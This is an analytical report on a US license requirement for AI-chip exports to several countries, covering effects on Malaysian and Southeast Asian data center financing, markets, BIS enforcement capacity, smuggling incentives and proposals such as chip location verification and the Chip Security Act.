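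| Singapore | About $9 billion | Amazon's plan for cloud spending from 2024 to 2028 |
| Brazil | $2.7 billion | Microsoft's plan for cloud and AI spending, announced in 2024 |

Most of the data center capacity Malaysia has approved has not been built yet. Its 117 projects have a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), while the industry estimate of current capacity is 1,400 megawatts. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap. Thailand's 42 data centers represent 3,400 megawatts, which probably also includes unfinished sites. The license requirement therefore threatens planned data centers more than existing ones, whose owners can keep using the chips they have.

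It is less clear who owns this capacity. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. These figures appear to cover every industry, and some of the money from Singapore may come from Chinese or American companies with offices there. The Amazon and Microsoft plans in the table show that American companies, which can use the exemption, have large projects in the region and in Brazil, but they don't show those companies' share of the market.

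Malaysia's approvals of data center investment may have been slowing before the November rule. Teoh puts approved data center investment at 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of 2026, and Mustaffa puts the total for data centers and cloud computing at 123.5 billion for the first nine months. If the two totals cover the same kinds of projects, companies won approval for only about 28 billion ringgit in the third quarter, compared with an average of 48 billion in each of the first two. One weak quarter could be chance, since a few large projects can dominate the total. Even so, slow approvals after November would not necessarily be an effect of the rule.

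### How can a license cost money even if BIS grants it?

Data center operators and chip sellers have to wait for a license decision. US regulations give BIS and the other departments that review applications 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, but that limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for an applicant to answer questions and time spent on some checks on the buyer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck in what one US official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. It also reported that BIS had taken an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023. Those figures are old and cover all kinds of goods, and the new requirement is too recent to have a useful average.

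Suppose a Malaysian operator has borrowed $200 million at 7 percent interest to build a data center, and the building is ready but the servers still need a license. The interest is $14 million a year, so a 38-day wait costs about $1.5 million and a six-month wait costs $7 million, not counting lost rent.

The seller can lose money too. Indosat, the Indonesian telecom company, paid about $100 million for its Blackwell servers. If servers like these lose their value evenly over five years, each month in a warehouse costs their owner about $1.7 million. The loss could be greater, because the price of renting a chip tends to fall when a better one comes out.

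Uncertainty can cost more than delay. If the lender in this example sees a 10 percent chance that BIS will refuse the license, and expects to recover only half of its money if that happens, its expected loss is $10 million, which is more than six months' interest. The lender might charge a higher rate, ask the operator to put in more of its own money, or wait. BIS could reduce this cost without approving more shipments by explaining how it will review applications from locally owned companies.

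Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, told Reuters that he was unclear how the rules would affect individual companies' financing, AsiaOne reported. An investment banker told Teoh that the problem for lenders is that a data center that can't get chips has no computing power to sell, however many customers want it.

Operators and sellers also have to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for "robust due diligence" under the rental control, and a supplier applying for a license to ship to Malaysia will need much of the same information. Some of this work should be familiar, because Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to Teoh.

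Nvidia's limit is much looser than the new control, though. A partner with 5,000 B200s could rent 2,450 of them to Chinese companies and stay within that limit. Those chips would provide about 88 million TPP, more than seven times the rental control's threshold. So an operator that has followed Nvidia's policy may still have to renegotiate its contracts or apply for a license.

Compliance is likely to be hardest for small companies, because legal fees don't fall in proportion to the number of chips in an application. Malaysian industry leaders and economists have asked for clearer guidance and help for affected companies, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). A mistake could also be very expensive. Teoh's banker said no lender would finance a company once the United States had begun investigating it.

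### Financing slowed before the rule

On 13 November, three days before the rule went on public display, Teoh reported that banking executives estimated about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia had stalled. They expected the delays to last up to six months, until Washington made its policy clear. Because the deals stalled before the requirement was published, the published requirement can't have caused the delays.

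Expectation of the rule could have caused financing problems before it was published. Lenders knew that new American controls were likely, and the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation, gave them another reason to worry about their borrowers' customers. The published rule specifies who needs a license but not how often BIS will grant one, so some lenders may keep waiting. The Asian loans worth $7.8 billion that Bloomberg identified after the announcement are better evidence that financing problems continued, but those borrowers served large Chinese companies, so their lenders may have been more concerned about the rental control than about shipments to Malaysia.

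YTL Power, a Malaysian utility that works with Nvidia and owns data centers, lost about an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, between 10 and 13 November, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

Latiff and Kok report that shares in YTL Power fell nearly another 10 percent and those in its parent, YTL Corp, fell 8 percent on 17 November, the first full trading day in Asia after the rule went on public display. If YTL Power started the day near its 13 November market value, it lost a little under 4 billion ringgit. Its shareholders may therefore have lost more in the week before the rule than they did that day.

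Some smaller companies fell further. MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, which build infrastructure for Malaysian data centers, both lost nearly 20 percent, according to International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026). Five data center stocks triggered a suspension of intraday short selling (bets that a price will fall before the day ends), according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026). Prices did not recover the next day, though The Star's *Bursa Malaysia slides as concerns remain over US chip restrictions* (2026) attributed this partly to a weak session on Wall Street.

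The rule very likely caused much of the fall on 17 November, given the timing and the companies involved, but the five-country requirement was not necessarily the reason. BIS announced the rental control at the same time, and that control threatens builders in Johor at least as much, because they were counting on Chinese tenants. Shares in suppliers of data center equipment in Japan and Taiwan also fell, some by more than 5 percent, although neither place is on the list. Investors seem to have expected less construction across the region as well as slower deliveries to the five countries.

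A fall in a share price also reflects what investors expect rather than what the company has already lost, so some of the fall could reverse if BIS starts granting licenses quickly.

### Nvidia's reported halt

The most direct effect on shipments became public on 26 November. Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around the chips, told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let the two companies ship the orders. The report did not name Brazil.

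The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies immediately commented. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply, or longer. The delayed orders may also still be filled. If the report is right, though, buyers were already going without servers a week after the rule took effect.

A blanket stop would go further than the rule, which exempts many shipments to American companies, but it could still make sense for Nvidia. The company often doesn't know where its chips end up, and American prosecutors had just secured a guilty plea in the Super Micro case. Nvidia could also stop all orders with one message, whereas checking them individually takes weeks. If the halt does include orders from American companies, the exemption has so far let fewer shipments through than the rule allows.

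Nvidia can probably afford a pause in shipments. ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia, one of the largest known projects in the region, would cost about $2.5 billion, which is less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. As long as customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can send them the servers that would have gone to Malaysian buyers. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur with no customers outside the region can't make up its losses elsewhere, and neither can an operator that has already finished its building.

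### Forecasts of lost investment

Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, expects data center investment in the Asia-Pacific region to slow and become more selective, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026). It sees pressure on operators that depend on Chinese customers and advanced American chips. Analysts at MBSB Bank expect licensing and customer checks to take longer for data centers that rely on Chinese AI companies or rent out chips through opaque arrangements.

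These forecasts are plausible, but they mostly concern the Chinese market. They are less relevant to a Malaysian operator with Malaysian customers, which the five-country requirement affects and the rental control doesn't. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors were still putting money into Johor but had become more selective, and that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to get funding.

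An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project was much gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But the manager also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had demand for it, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. Locking in an energy price could be worth more to the operators than the penalty for not using the power.

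That makes the forecast less alarming than it sounds. If an operator reserved power as a gamble, some of that capacity might never have been built, whatever the rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry was already facing questions about its financing and returns. To estimate what the rule costs, one would have to compare construction with what companies would have built without it, and signed electricity contracts are a poor guide to what they would have built.

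### Who might gain?

American cloud companies are the most obvious candidates to benefit from the requirement, because the exemption should let them promise customers new chips by a certain date once shipments resume. This advantage is inferred from the terms of the rule, and measuring it will require data on new contracts or market shares. American companies will also lose some business, because the rental control covers their Chinese customers. Some Malaysian landlords could benefit by leasing their buildings to American tenants that bring their own servers.

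Operators that already have chips may also benefit. If new servers are slow to arrive, a company in Bangkok with a few thousand H100s can charge more rent for them, provided it doesn't depend on Chinese AI developers as customers. Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centers with established customers and a wider range of services might avoid the worst effects. Data centers in Malaysia also run social media and online shopping services, which often don't need the most advanced chips.

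Operators can get chips faster in India, the Philippines and other countries without a destination-based license requirement. But a project built around a large Chinese AI developer would still be subject to the rental control there. An operator would also need land and a power connection, which can take far longer to get than a license, and the Commerce secretary could add the new country to the list before the building was finished. A short wait for a license probably won't cause many projects to move, but frequent refusals might.

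Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could gain customers inside China, since a developer that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Johor has more reason to buy Chinese ones. How much they gain depends on whether they can make more chips. If they already sell everything they produce, extra demand would mainly raise their prices at first. They would find it harder to replace Nvidia in Malaysian data centers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, so a Malaysian operator that bought them to avoid waiting for a license could risk a violation by using them.

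## Can the license requirement be enforced, and would it stop diversion?

The license requirement will probably stop the simplest kind of smuggling, in which a dealer with no data center buys servers for Malaysia or Thailand and sends them on to China. Better-organized smugglers may still get licenses by lying, and catching them depends on inspections after delivery. BIS had only 25 enforcement officers abroad in mid-2026, and they deal with every kind of controlled product.

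### What does a license add to the existing ban?

Sending the chips on from Malaysia to China without a license was already illegal, but until November a supplier usually decided on its own whether a Malaysian buyer seemed honest. Now BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave the factory.

BIS can compare the application with company records, intelligence and earlier applications. It can also run a pre-license check to establish whether the end user is genuine, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) explains. A company that ordered 500 servers but had no building, electricity supply or customers would have trouble passing.

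As a condition of the license, BIS could also require the buyer to keep the servers at a named address, report their serial numbers and admit inspectors. With just the address and serial numbers, an inspector could check whether the servers were still there.

Violations also become easier to prove, because BIS no longer has to show that the seller suspected a resale to China. Lying becomes riskier too, because lies like those alleged in the Singapore fraud case would violate the EAR if told in a license application, whether or not the servers reached China. Prosecutors seeking a criminal conviction would still have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully.

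### How could smugglers get past the review?

BIS reviewers rely heavily on what the applicant and the buyer tell them. A front company with a real address and a contract for data center space can look much like an honest startup. The Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case was such a large customer that it might well have received a license.

How carefully BIS reviews applications matters as much as whether exporters have to apply. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that before the Trump administration, BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licenses even for sensitive technologies. As the current head of BIS, he had a reason to criticize his predecessors, but if he was right, a license requirement does little by itself to ensure scrutiny.

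Some smugglers won't apply for a license and may instead misdescribe the goods or falsely claim the exemption for American companies. The requirement makes it easier for prosecutors to charge them, but a supplier, customs officer or informant still has to notice the shipment.

### Who checks the servers after delivery?

BIS conducts inspections after delivery, which it calls post-shipment verifications. According to the Inspector General, specialists first search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then tell export control officers which ones to verify. Licensing should help with the first step by giving BIS records of servers that never pass through the United States.

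The second step requires people. The table compares BIS's resources for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, with what the Trump administration requested for 2027. The total budget figures come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the rest come from Kessler.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
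| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress may provide most of the money. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million for BIS in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which would provide about five-sixths of the increase the administration wanted. But BIS would then have to hire and train the new staff, so few of them are likely to be inspecting data centers in early 2027.

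BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and now has 25. It does not seem to have published how many of them work in Asia or Latin America. In 2024, a single officer in Singapore reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia, and none of BIS's long-established posts was in Latin America. BIS can also send agents from the United States or ask embassy staff to make a visit, so it can still do some checks in Brazil.

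BIS reported completing roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, including checks before and after shipment, for all kinds of goods. There is no well-known later total, and no public count for AI chips. An officer who inspected two data centers a week would need more than a year to visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once, while smugglers can move a server in days.

Two recent audits suggest that BIS has also had trouble managing its checks. In May, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS picked out risky shipments, recorded the results and completed enforcement actions under its controls on Russia and Belarus. A second audit, in June, found that BIS was not monitoring some verifications in China and Hong Kong effectively, according to the law firm Parker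 Poe (2026). BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the first audit and all of those in the second. Neither audit covered Southeast Asia or Brazil, and the first looked at 2022 and 2023, but BIS will need the same skills to inspect data centers in Johor.

American officers also need local cooperation, because they can't legally force their way into a Malaysian building. Singapore has offered to arrange visits, while Malaysia's government says it doesn't know who is importing the chips. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's access to US goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the stricter Entity List. The threat of being listed would discourage a company that hopes to keep buying chips, but not a front company whose owners plan to abandon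 it once the servers are gone.

### Are the penalties large enough?

BIS has begun to impose much larger fines. Kessler said its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 it had already doubled its 2025 total for administrative penalties. Recent cases include a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty for Cadence over chip design software, and $36 million in penalties in a case involving Bosch.

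These were established companies with assets and reputations to protect. Their cases should encourage Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro to check buyers more carefully, which could do more to stop smuggling than BIS's own inspections. The cases are weaker evidence that BIS can deter a smuggler who uses a shell company and has no money.

BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were still too low. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value per violation, compared with up to $1.2 million under the law on military exports, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026).

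Suppose a smuggler can make $120,000 by sending a $400,000 server to China, and the only risk is the maximum fine of $800,000. Smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of being fined is below about 13 percent (120,000 divided by 920,000). Congress could make it less profitable by raising the fine, and the license requirement could do the same by making smugglers easier to catch. The possibility of prison is a bigger deterrent than a fine, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest.

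Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters' figures support this so far. In fiscal year 2025, BIS's enforcement unit cost $87 million and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. A few large settlements can dominate such totals, though, so doubling the number of agents wouldn't necessarily double them. New agents would have plenty of work, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average workload at 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent.

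### Will smugglers move to other countries?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued in a letter to Congress that smuggling runs through places with little capacity to enforce export controls, so BIS needs officers there. If that is right, smugglers who find Malaysia too difficult can look for another country with weak enforcement.

The Commerce secretary's power to add countries to the list will help only if the secretary uses it quickly. BIS took three years to extend its license requirement from Vietnam to Malaysia, and a smuggling network can set up a new front company much faster.

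Still, the requirement can be useful even if it doesn't stop smuggling. If smugglers have to keep changing countries, they will probably deliver fewer chips and charge more for them. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule leaves unclear how to measure success. One measure is the gap between the price of smuggled chips in China and the ordinary price elsewhere. If demand and legal supply had not changed much, a widening gap would suggest that smuggling had become harder. The number of seizures is weaker evidence, because it could rise with either better enforcement or more smuggling.

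### Do honest buyers bear most of the burden?

Few of the buyers the requirement affects are likely to be smugglers, so most of the delay and paperwork falls on honest companies. BIS might reply that it can't tell which buyers are honest until it examines them, and that front companies succeed by looking ordinary.

That reply justifies a review but not a slow or confusing one. A week before BIS announced the rule, Powers (2026) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The analysis, by experts at the University of Georgia and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out four steps to keep the resulting compliance burden manageable.

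The budget request supports their concern. BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, but only 38 engineers to help with license determinations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Those engineers would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* criticizes BIS's budget statement for containing nothing about building up licensing, outreach or guidance.

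More enforcement agents could catch more smugglers, but they won't shorten the wait for legitimate buyers, such as a Thai hospital ordering servers. BIS could help with both problems by quickly approving buyers it already knows and spending the time saved on reviewing unfamiliar ones.

### Will tighter controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, analysts at the research firm, reply that the Chinese government is already trying to replace American chips with Chinese ones. So looser controls might bring in revenue without making China more dependent.

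Goujon and Reynolds also estimated how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter policy, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licenses for H200 sales to China. The table shows their estimates for 2030.

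| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 17 times | 5 times |

These estimates partly support the critics, because the American lead in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make. But even if the critics are entirely right that tighter controls would make Chinese production grow quickly and looser ones would keep it slow, the lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. On these estimates, tighter controls never produce a smaller American lead than looser ones in 2030, and they double it from 6 to 12 times in 2027.

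The estimates combine several policies, so they don't show the effect of the five-country requirement alone, and they measure only computing power. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, another CSIS analysis, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation at home.

So far there is little public evidence that customers in the five countries are switching to Chinese chips because of the license requirement.

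### Could chips be tracked after they are sold?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which increase demand for Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more smuggling. It proposes location verification to avoid this tradeoff. If a seller could confirm that chips were still in Johor, BIS could approve more sales there with less risk.

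The method that the group favors uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key stored inside it, so that another computer can't easily answer in its place. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

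This method can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though inspectors could start with the chips that don't reply. It also depends on keeping the secret key secure. And it doesn't prevent remote access, because a chip in Johor that is rented to ByteDance would pass the location check.

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the main bill on location checks does not require kill switches or any other mechanism that could impair a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected to the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

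Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. So the basic method looks feasible, though nobody has shown publicly how well it resists determined smugglers.

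### The Chip Security Act and other proposals

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The requirement would apply to exports to any foreign country, so smugglers couldn't avoid it by moving from Malaysia to the Philippines.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location checks by signal, however, because Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give dishonest owners time to prepare. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is a good one, since the accused in the Super Micro case allegedly switched serial number stickers just before an inspection. A July 2025 draft also allowed certain companies headquartered in the US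 to certify that they still had all their chips (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The table compares the main ways to detect or prevent diversion.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement | BIS learns who the buyer is before shipment | A convincing front company may pass | In force in the five countries |
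| Location checks by signal | The seller can confirm roughly where a working chip is | A disconnected chip can't reply | An option in the Chip Security Act |
| On-site inspections | Inspectors can match serial numbers and test machines | Advance notice lets smugglers prepare | BIS does some, and the bill could require more |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Insiders have a reason to report false declarations | Someone has to come forward | Passed by the Senate but not yet law |

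The Senate unanimously passed the whistleblower proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). It would probably cost much less than hiring hundreds of new agents, and it addresses the license system's main weakness, because a front company's employees may know that its application is false. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, even though there was no reward.

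The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters now want to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators were preparing in July to include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two other bills meant to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

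On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a "significant endorsement". Scott's support improves the bill's chances, but Congress had not settled the final text. Some conservatives oppose the plan, including Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman. His *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) calls for a defense bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

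### What have members of Congress said about the rule?

Members of both parties want stricter chip controls, but they have said little about whether licenses will stop smuggling through the five countries. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", according to the committee.

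Democrats have focused on the Commerce Department's enforcement record. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that America can't keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren had already used a legal power to demand information about what she called the administration's failure to enforce its chip controls on China. House Democrats have also asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

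Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They could ask BIS how many applications it has received for the five countries, how many it has refused and how many data centers it has inspected. BIS has not published any of those figures.
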